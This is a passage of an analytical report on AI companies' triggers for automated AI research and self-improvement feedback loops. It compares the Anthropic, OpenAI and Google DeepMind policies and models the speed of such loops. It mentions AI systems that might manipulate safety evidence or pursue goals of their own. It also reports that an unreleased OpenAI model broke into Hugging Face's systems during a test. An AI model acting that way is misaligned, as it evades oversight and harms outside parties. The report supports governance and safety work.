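# Whether AI Research Automation Triggers Can Fire Before a Self-Improvement Feedback Loop

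## What are these triggers, and what would they have to come before?

Several companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies on what they will do if their models become dangerous. Most of the dangers these policies cover involve outsiders using a model, for example to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Another is the automation of AI research within the companies themselves, where AI systems do the engineering, run the experiments and make the decisions that go into building better AI systems. For each danger, a policy typically sets a trigger, which consists of a threshold (a level of capability or acceleration that the company will watch for) and an obligation attached to it, such as stronger security.

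The trigger for AI research is meant to guard against a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster than people can respond. It can do this only if it takes effect while people still have time to act, and a fast enough loop would leave them very little.

### If-then commitments

A trigger of this kind is an if-then commitment, a promise made in advance to take a given action if a given capability appears. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, gives the example of a company that worries a future model could guide someone without specialist training through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company promises that if a model can do this, it will release the model only in settings where a determined user reliably fails to get such advice, and will guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained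 model, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. If it cannot do both, it will neither release the model nor keep a copy.

Such a promise requires little of the company until the capability is close, so people can agree on the same text whether they expect the danger next year or never. It also gives the company a deadline for its safeguards, which is the date the capability is forecast to arrive. The primer notes that nobody can run the real test, which would mean asking amateurs to build and release a weapon, so companies run easier tests and infer from the results whether the capability is present. To allow for this uncertainty, it describes a buffer, where the company acts when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present.

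Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that version paired levels of capability with required safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had published some kind of safety policy by December 2025. Companies often revise these policies. Anthropic substantially rewrote its own in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, so summaries from 2025 quote wording that the company has since replaced.

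### Why AI research is on the list

Six of the twelve policies that METR compared treat automated AI research as a danger in its own right, alongside weapons and cyberattacks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the coding company Magic. Meta's policy mentions it only as something that could make other capabilities grow. A model that writes good training code harms nobody directly, but the concern, according to METR, is that capabilities, including dangerous ones, could grow or spread faster than anyone can arrange oversight and safeguards.

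Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) contains the fullest early argument. It uses "tripwire" to mean what this report calls a threshold. (Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.) He estimated that the top teams working on frontier AI had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. A model that could do their work could be copied, which might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers or more. If progress then sped up dramatically, models could soon become far better than people at the tasks behind every other threshold on the list, from weapons design to hacking to persuasion. Methods of building AI would also change quickly, which could raise the chance of models with harmful goals of their own. And a company or country a few months ahead of its rivals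 could end up with vastly more capable systems.

By Karnofsky's criteria, this danger calls for a promise in advance. He leaves out risks that society could contain after seeing the first cases. If AI made fraud easier, for example, early incidents would lead banks to spend more on detecting it, and the worst might never happen. Society can learn this way only if there is enough time between the first incident and the worst one. Rapid progress across many fields at once would shorten that time in all of them, and he concludes that it might be important to prepare for a wide range of risks, including some that still look remote, before a model reaches the threshold.

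### From Good's argument to the present concern

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described a self-improvement loop in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, but declined to guess on what principles. He also forecast that people would more probably than not build the first one within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

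Good's loop begins at a definite moment, when a machine better than everyone at everything first runs. The present concern is a loop that could build up gradually. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, describes such a loop. AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, which effectively enlarges the research workforce. The larger workforce produces better AI systems, and these take over more of the tasks and do them faster. The paper concentrates on a software feedback loop, in which the gains come from better data, algorithms and code and need no additional chips. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction. The paper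 defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Whether the loop would get that far depends on how much it is slowed, for instance by ideas becoming harder to find or by a shortage of computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion but are likely approaching it.

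Others doubt that the pieces form a loop. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that much of the recent improvement comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and may not carry over to the rest of research. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents tackled the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but did poorly at taking in feedback and abandoning an approach that had plainly failed. Chan and colleagues, however, cite studies in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. The evidence on research judgment is therefore mixed, and it concerns models that their makers replace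 every few months. The dispute bears heavily on how likely the loop is but less on whether a trigger is worth having, since an if-then commitment is designed for people who disagree about that likelihood.

### Four events and a deadline

For a trigger to work, four things have to happen in order: a model meets the threshold, someone notices, the company declares that the model has met it, and the company, perhaps with others, builds the safeguards. The declaration brings the obligation into force. Each step after the first takes time, and AI progress continues in the meantime.

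Warning time is the time between a model meeting the threshold and the point at which safeguards would come too late. The trigger works only if noticing that the model has met the threshold, declaring it and building the safeguards take less than the warning time in total. The deadline depends on the safeguard. Security against theft has to be in place before a thief can copy a model that does the work of a research team, because nobody can recall the copy. A plan for detecting models that pursue goals of their own has to exist before such models do most of the research.

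The following figures, in months, are invented and serve only to show how the comparison behaves.

| | Slower loop | Faster loop | Faster loop, earlier threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Declaring | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Building safeguards | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total delay | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Warning time | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| Result | 3 months to spare | 3 months late | 1 month to spare |

The company finishes three months early in the slower loop, but the same company, acting the same way, finishes three months late in the faster one. Better monitoring alone would not be enough in the faster loop, because even if the company noticed on the first day that the threshold had been crossed, declaring and building would still take nine months, which is all the time available. Moving the threshold to a capability that appears four months sooner would help by lengthening the warning time. Starting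 to build before the declaration would also help, since the delays add up in full only when each step waits for the previous one to finish.

A faster loop also shortens the warning time, while some of the delays stay the same. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines and give them one by one. In mostly digital fields such as computer security, they expect attack and defense might keep pace with each other.

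A pause would affect the warning time more than any of these adjustments. If a company stops using its models to develop better ones, its own loop stops, and the warning time grows for as long as the pause lasts. But its rivals' loops continue, so the Carnegie Endowment primer allows for escape clauses, which let a company drop its commitments if a competitor that has made none is close to building more capable models.

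### Leading and lagging indicators

How much warning a threshold gives depends largely on what it measures. A leading indicator, such as a new capability, appears before the acceleration it warns of. A lagging indicator, such as a measured doubling of the pace of progress, appears only once the acceleration is under way. OpenAI's policy uses both terms. Its highest threshold for AI self-improvement, as METR quotes it, is met either by a superhuman AI research scientist (leading) or by progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustainable for several months (lagging).

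*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of researchers and policy experts, explains why it is hard to choose between these triggers. Tests of research skill can give early warning, because models acquire an ability before people come to rely on it, but the tests do not reproduce the conditions of real work. Information about how a company actually uses AI reflects those conditions but arrives later. A company that relies on tests risks declaring a trigger met too soon and adopting costly safeguards against an acceleration that never arrives. A company that waits until it has measured an acceleration can be more certain, but by then the loop may have been running for months.

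### Three ways to fail

A trigger can fail because its threshold is set too late. Suppose a company promises to act when AI can do all the work of its research staff, but the dangerous acceleration begins when AI does most of it. Even if the company tested its models perfectly and responded within days, its safeguards would arrive after the acceleration had begun. To fix this, the company would have to change the threshold in its policy.

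A trigger can also fail because nobody notices that a model has met a well-placed threshold. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from software engineering, through conducting experiments and proposing ideas, to setting a research direction. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warned that data on those tasks might not appear until shortly before full automation. A test can also understate a model that would do better with different instructions or more tools. Outsiders are even less able to notice, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. The report describes how progress could accelerate enormously inside a company, in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside it.

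The remaining failure is responding too slowly. The company knows that its model has met the threshold but spends months deciding whether to say so, or it declares promptly but needs longer to build the safeguards than the loop allows. Karnofsky reserves if-then commitments for safeguards that are hard to put in place, some of which need advance preparation or even new inventions, so we should expect them to take a long time to build. Chan and colleagues describe legal and institutional safeguards as taking years.

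### Before the loop, during it, or never

A trigger may fire before the loop starts, during it, or never, and the same threshold could do any of these depending on how automation unfolds. In one scenario the workshop report describes, AI takes over an ever larger share of research and each gain speeds up the next. An early automation threshold would fire before this explosion, and a threshold based on measured acceleration would fire in the middle of it. The boundary between before and during is blurred because, as Chan and colleagues concede, nobody has yet precisely defined when an explosion begins. In another scenario, AI also takes over more and more research, but the gains are too small to sustain the process and capabilities level off. An automation threshold would fire in this case too, but no explosion would follow.

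A threshold requiring full automation might never be met in two very different situations. In the first, AI automates coding and the running of experiments but remains unable to devise research programs, so people still set the pace and little harm comes of the threshold going unmet. But the report also describes a case in which progress becomes very rapid even though people remain central to research, because they keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Karnofsky allows for something similar, in which AI gains abilities that complement those of researchers and speeds up progress without replacing anyone. A trigger that requires AI to replace researchers would not fire in either of these rapid-progress cases. Karnofsky's proposed threshold therefore has an alternative condition, a dramatic acceleration by any mechanism, which covers such cases but is a lagging indicator.

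## What do the companies' thresholds say, and what follows when one is met?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pair a condition about AI replacing researchers with one about the pace of progress, much as Karnofsky proposed. They differ on how many researchers AI must be able to replace and how much progress must speed up, and even more on what should happen once a threshold is met. OpenAI's policy calls for a halt to development, while Google DeepMind's calls for tighter security and a safety review. Anthropic's mostly requires analysis and disclosure, and obliges the company to slow down only in certain competitive situations.

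### Anthropic: from an entry-level researcher to the whole staff

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Its closest equivalent covered autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, and added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic reasoned that such models could bring rapid and unpredictable advances that outpace its ability to evaluate new risks, and that they might also give early warning that AI was about to automate research in other fields.

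Version 2.1, of March 2025, divided the new threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. It reached the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Once a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing their own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

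On February 10, 2026, Anthropic recorded in the public log of changes to its policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level (Anthropic, 2026). It added that ruling out that a model had reached it was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on that judgment.

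Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single, much higher threshold. Anthropic gave up its earlier warning level when it could barely rule out that its models had reached that level. Part of the old duty remains, because Anthropic must now discuss the danger of misaligned models in its Risk Reports whether or not any model has crossed the new threshold.

Version 3.4 contains two conditions, and meeting either is enough. One is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. This includes the people who decide what to work on, whereas the old test concerned only the most junior researcher. A model that could do nearly all of the staff's work but still needed a few people to set its direction would not meet this condition.

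The other condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubled rate of progress plausibly due in large part to the automation of research. Anthropic has had to explain several times what a doubled rate means.

### What counts as a doubling

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' output. In version 3.1, of April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant AI progress, measured by the capabilities of AI as a whole. This condition is harder to meet than doubling researchers' output. Researchers who are twice as productive still have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments, so the rate of progress will usually increase by less than a factor of two.

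A footnote to the current version gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that "effective" scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, effective scale would have to grow about 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, not 18 times.

In this example, if computing power kept growing only threefold a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year for overall progress to double. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress, so the pace of software progress would have to triple.

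Version 3.4 settled the baseline: progress must be twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The second condition is harder to meet if progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose that, before AI contributed much to research, AI improved by at most 10 points a year on a hypothetical index. Ideas have since become harder to find, and without AI's help the figure would now be 5. If AI's help brings it back to 10, AI has doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met. The index would have to rise by 20 points a year, four times the rate without AI's help.

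Anthropic's threshold doesn't count a steady pace of progress, even if AI is helping to sustain it, because AI's help and the slowdown from other causes may continue to cancel out. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and the choice is coherent for that purpose. However, AI could be doing a large part of the research, and people could have come to depend on it, without enough acceleration to meet the threshold.

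Some of the wording makes the condition easier to meet. Anthropic has to find it only "plausible" that automation, rather than more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity, accounts for much of the doubling. It may also act on a doubling that it "observes or expects", so although the condition is a lagging indicator, Anthropic could declare the threshold met before the doubling happens if it trusted its forecast enough.

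The company has revised this definition twice in less than five months and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder obligations, but version 3.4 does not add any.

### What Anthropic would have to do

Alongside the threshold, Anthropic lists the steps it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. It separately lists recommendations for all frontier developers, including itself, but it cannot promise to follow them if the others do not.

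Under the recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, even a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on the five-level scale of RAND, an American research organization. The developer should make the same argument about malicious insiders, and its controls should bind even the chief executive. It should also argue that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are for some other reason unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By this point AI systems may be doing much of the research behind these arguments, so the developer should consider carefully whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

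Anthropic's plan for itself consists of work it expects to manage in any case:

- ambitious research projects on protecting models against the best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development activities, which AI systems search for security threats and for suspicious behavior by staff or models
- regular assessments of how its models behave, including attempts to trick its own auditing methods
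- internal testers who find more ways around its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty program do
- Risk Reports on how all of this is going

Little of this begins when a model meets the threshold. The plan summarizes commitments from elsewhere in the policy and from the company's safety roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic had already launched the security research projects by April 2026, which saves time.

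Crossing this threshold mainly changes a model's status. Anthropic then calls it "highly capable", which activates two other parts of the policy, one of which concerns outside review. In the summary of the plan, Anthropic promises that at least one independent expert party will review the Risk Reports. The detailed rules guarantee a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a project. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that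 rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

The other part consists of the commitments about competitors, which contain what is left of the promise to pause.

### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 (February 2026) removed that promise. Version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the current text says that it would "strongly consider" pausing even when it isn't required to.

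Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, because the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

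A critic can reply that the company could have prepared for it without giving up the rule, by adding an escape clause of the kind the Carnegie Endowment primer describes. A promise to pause also matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Withdrawing it in advance gives rivals one less reason to make the same promise, and no developer will pause if each waits for proof that the others will.

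Anthropic's argument is more persuasive when several companies are level, because one company's pause then stops only one of several feedback loops. It is much weaker when one company is well ahead, since that company's pause may stop the only loop that is running. Anthropic's remaining commitments follow this distinction. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has such an argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

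Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make a strong argument for safety. The delay lasts until Anthropic matches or exceeds those competitors' overall level of protection. If a competitor only adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay.

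This leaves out the case people worry about most, in which a careless rival is close behind, and any case in which Anthropic cannot tell how close its rivals are. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether one of its scenarios applies. Because companies first run new models in secret, clear evidence that no rival is near would be hard to get. Uncertainty about competitors did not affect the duty to pause under the old rule, but it removes that duty under the new one.

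### OpenAI: an assistant for everyone, then a halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact, compared with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. This threshold is for researcher uplift and comes well before full automation. OpenAI treats reaching it as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as the point by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require.

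When a model reaches the High level in self-improvement, OpenAI's only specific obligation is to have security controls that meet its High standard. For a model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use the model.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is capable of "recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators would establish this. The leading indicator is a superhuman AI research scientist, and the lagging indicator is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI measures the pace in full generations of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3. Its example is four weeks per generation, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

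*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an online forum, objects that nobody could measure the lagging indicator as written. The framework does not define a generational improvement, explain how to judge whether two improvements are equivalent, or say how many months count as "several". The critique also notes that self-improvement was the only danger tracked by OpenAI that no outside evaluator had examined for GPT-5.5. The leading indicator does not require measuring pace, but OpenAI would still have to decide what makes a research scientist superhuman.

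Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the strongest obligation that the three companies attach to AI research. Its weakness is that the framework did not contain the standard, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in response to the 2025 text. OpenAI would have to write the conditions for ending the halt, possibly while losing its market position because of it. The framework also requires safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a written standard alone would not be enough.

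If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on the safeguards before making a formal determination, which could also save time. That determination begins with the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. Senior management can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it judges that a model warrants them and suitable ones are available.

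OpenAI has a particular reason to expect that it will need these rules, because it is deliberately working toward something close to the capability that should halt development under its policy. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop.

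### How OpenAI applied a Critical level in 2026

OpenAI's first experience with a Critical level came in cybersecurity. During a test in the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI found early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and on August 7 it began treating Astra accordingly.

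OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial pause in development. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer but continued with smaller ones. Work with Astra had to move into more isolated computing environments, and much of that work stayed paused until the move was complete. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

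OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place. It judged the safeguards sufficient to release the model, and did so on September 3.

OpenAI thus read "halt further development" as a selective pause that ended once it was satisfied with its new safeguards. That reading is defensible, since the framework makes the halt conditional on safeguards. The two-week pause also followed the Hugging Face break-in, so the threshold may not have caused it alone. The episode is still the best available evidence of how OpenAI would treat the Critical level for self-improvement, and it suggests that some research would continue during the pause. This matters more for AI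 research than for cyberattacks, because the continuing research is itself the danger.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. It did not announce a revision until August 18, eleven days after it began treating Astra as possibly Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company no longer considered the framework a good fit for the systems it was building. OpenAI was still using the self-improvement levels in November, when it rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

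OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It lists self-improvement as one way people could lose control of a model, but OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires in a risk area if another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

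Fortune (2025) reported that the updated framework divided safety experts. The newspaper-style summary, that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, is accurate but omits conditions that make the clause fairly narrow. The clause's reasoning also fits some dangers better than others. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, one more such model may add little risk, but a second company in a self-improvement loop adds another chance of producing a model that nobody can control.

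OpenAI and Anthropic place the burden of proof on opposite sides. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has gone ahead without them, while Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or well protected. So when neither company knows what its competitors are doing, OpenAI's rule favors stopping, while Anthropic's allows it to continue.

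### Google DeepMind: acceleration and automation

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, now at version 3.1, has separate levels for acceleration and automation. In version 3, from September 2025, a model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has risen substantially above historical rates. This is a lagging indicator because both the use and the faster progress must already have happened, and the company decides what counts as "substantially".

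A model reaches Google DeepMind's automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. This is a leading indicator because the model only has to be capable of doing the work. The cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's. A model that could replace researchers at four times their cost would meet Anthropic's cost condition but probably not Google DeepMind's.

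Google DeepMind's framework recommends security at about RAND's level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. It also calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For most dangers, the company reviews this argument before releasing a model publicly. For advanced AI research capabilities, version 3 extended the review to large-scale internal use, so it also covers models that are never released.

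Google DeepMind also tries to build in some warning by setting the alert thresholds on its tests below the dangerous level. A model should then trigger an alert before the next round of testing could find it already above that level. Like the others, the company makes allowance for competitors. It recommends some of its safeguards for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

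### The three policies compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | All research scientists and engineers, within 5 times the cost | High: a mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Any AI research team at Google, at similar cost |
| Faster progress | Twice both the expected and the fastest past pace, plausibly through automation | Critical: five times the 2024 pace for several months | Substantially above historical rates |
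| Halt or delay | Only if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | At Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards | Large-scale use subject to a safety review |
| Security | Own research and monitoring; RAND level 4 as advice to the industry | High standard at the High level; Critical standard still to be specified in the 2025 text | About RAND level 3 for acceleration, 4 for automation |
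| Safety argument | Advice to the industry; binding on Anthropic if clearly ahead | Internal report on safeguards | Safety case, including for large-scale internal use |
| Outside review | Guaranteed if a Risk Report has major redactions | At OpenAI's discretion | No fixed requirement in version 3 |
| If rivals are less careful | No duty to delay if they are close | May relax safeguards, under strict conditions | May not adopt some safeguards alone |

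## Can better software alone sustain a feedback loop, and how fast would it run?

Companies set thresholds for AI research partly because progress might keep accelerating even without more chips. Two opposing effects determine whether it would. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, which speeds up research. But researchers tend to use up the easiest ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the one before. Economists weigh these effects with a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995, and many studies of the software feedback loop start from it.

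### A model of the loop

Jones's model uses a production function, a formula for how much output a producer gets from given amounts of inputs. A bakery's production function gives the number of loaves it can bake with a certain number of ovens and bakers. In AI research, the output is better software, and the inputs are research labor and existing software.

Let A be the level of software, measured by how much work AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much. Let L be the amount of research labor. The model gives the yearly improvement in software as:

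improvement in A = k × A^(1−b) × L^a

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent a describes the returns to labor. If a were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. Economists usually assume a is somewhat below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With a = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

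Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = k × L^a ÷ A^b

Suppose people do all the research and the company stops hiring. L stays the same while A rises, so the growth rate falls. With b = 0.5, it falls by about 30% each time the software doubles. The company can keep the growth rate steady only by hiring more and more researchers.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles too. Because L is now proportional to A, the formula becomes (with a new constant k):

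growth rate of A = k × A^(a−b)

Growth speeds up if a is greater than b, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if a is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = a/b, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research labor. They then ask whether r exceeds 1. If it does, doubling the labor more than doubles the software, which then more than doubles the labor again.

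Two cases with invented values show how much accelerating loops can differ. In the mild case, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5. Each doubling of the software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, so each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. In the sharp case, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, and each doubling takes about 0.66 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the fifth takes about 3.4 months in the mild case and less than four weeks in the sharp one.

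Chan and colleagues do the same calculation with real estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for the research institute Epoch AI. Averaged over three subfields of AI research, the estimates are a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. Chan and colleagues base the 4.5 months for the first doubling on recent progress in training efficiency. They find that progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way.

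| | Mild case | Sharp case | Chan and colleagues' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.40 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.01 |
| r = a/b | 1.2 | 3 | 1.4 |
| a − b | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Time until progress is ten times as fast | 5 years | 1 year | 17 months |
| Software improvement by then | 10 billion times | 46 times | About 370 times |

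The value of r determines whether the loop accelerates, and the difference between a and b determines how sharply. Chan and colleagues' value of 1.40 for a implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, contrary to the usual assumption that duplicated work makes the gain less than proportional. If a were 0.6 and b were smaller in the same proportion, r would still be about 1.4, but the tenfold speedup would take about three years. Knowing only that r exceeds 1 is therefore not enough to tell how much time people would have to respond.

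In the mild case, shown in the last row of the table, software would have to become ten billion times as efficient before progress was ten times as fast, and efficiency might well reach some limit first. A loop with r only slightly above 1 could look like ordinary progress for years and then level off.

The model cannot hold indefinitely when r is above 1. In the sharp case, the ever-shorter doublings take only about 13 months in total, after which A would be infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He treats the infinity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before that point.

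### What history suggests about r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If a field's software doubled twice while its research workforce doubled once, r would be 2. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects several such estimates and adds his own.

Two of them come from Forethought, a research organization. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared the time software took to double in different fields with the growth in research inputs. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used data on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill examined several fields, including language models and computer vision, and estimated the research labor in each by counting the people who had published papers in it. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs. Tadepalli himself compared the falling cost of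 running AI at a fixed level of performance with the growth in staff at leading AI companies.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
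| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.1 | 0.45 to 2.5 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The data also fit the question poorly. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently its models run, but most of the estimates measure how efficiently developers train them. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether r is the same for both. Counting authors is also unreliable, because a narrow definition of a field leaves out people in neighboring fields whose work also drove its progress.

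Some omissions suggest that the true r is higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made to a model after its initial training and improvements in the tools it uses. They also treat a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although an exceptional researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. But the estimates come from a period when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains they attribute to software may have come from more chips.

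### When AI does only part of the research

The simple model starts with AI already doing all the research. Tadepalli considers the period when people still do some of it, and separates two kinds of progress. He uses "capability" for the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" for how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power.

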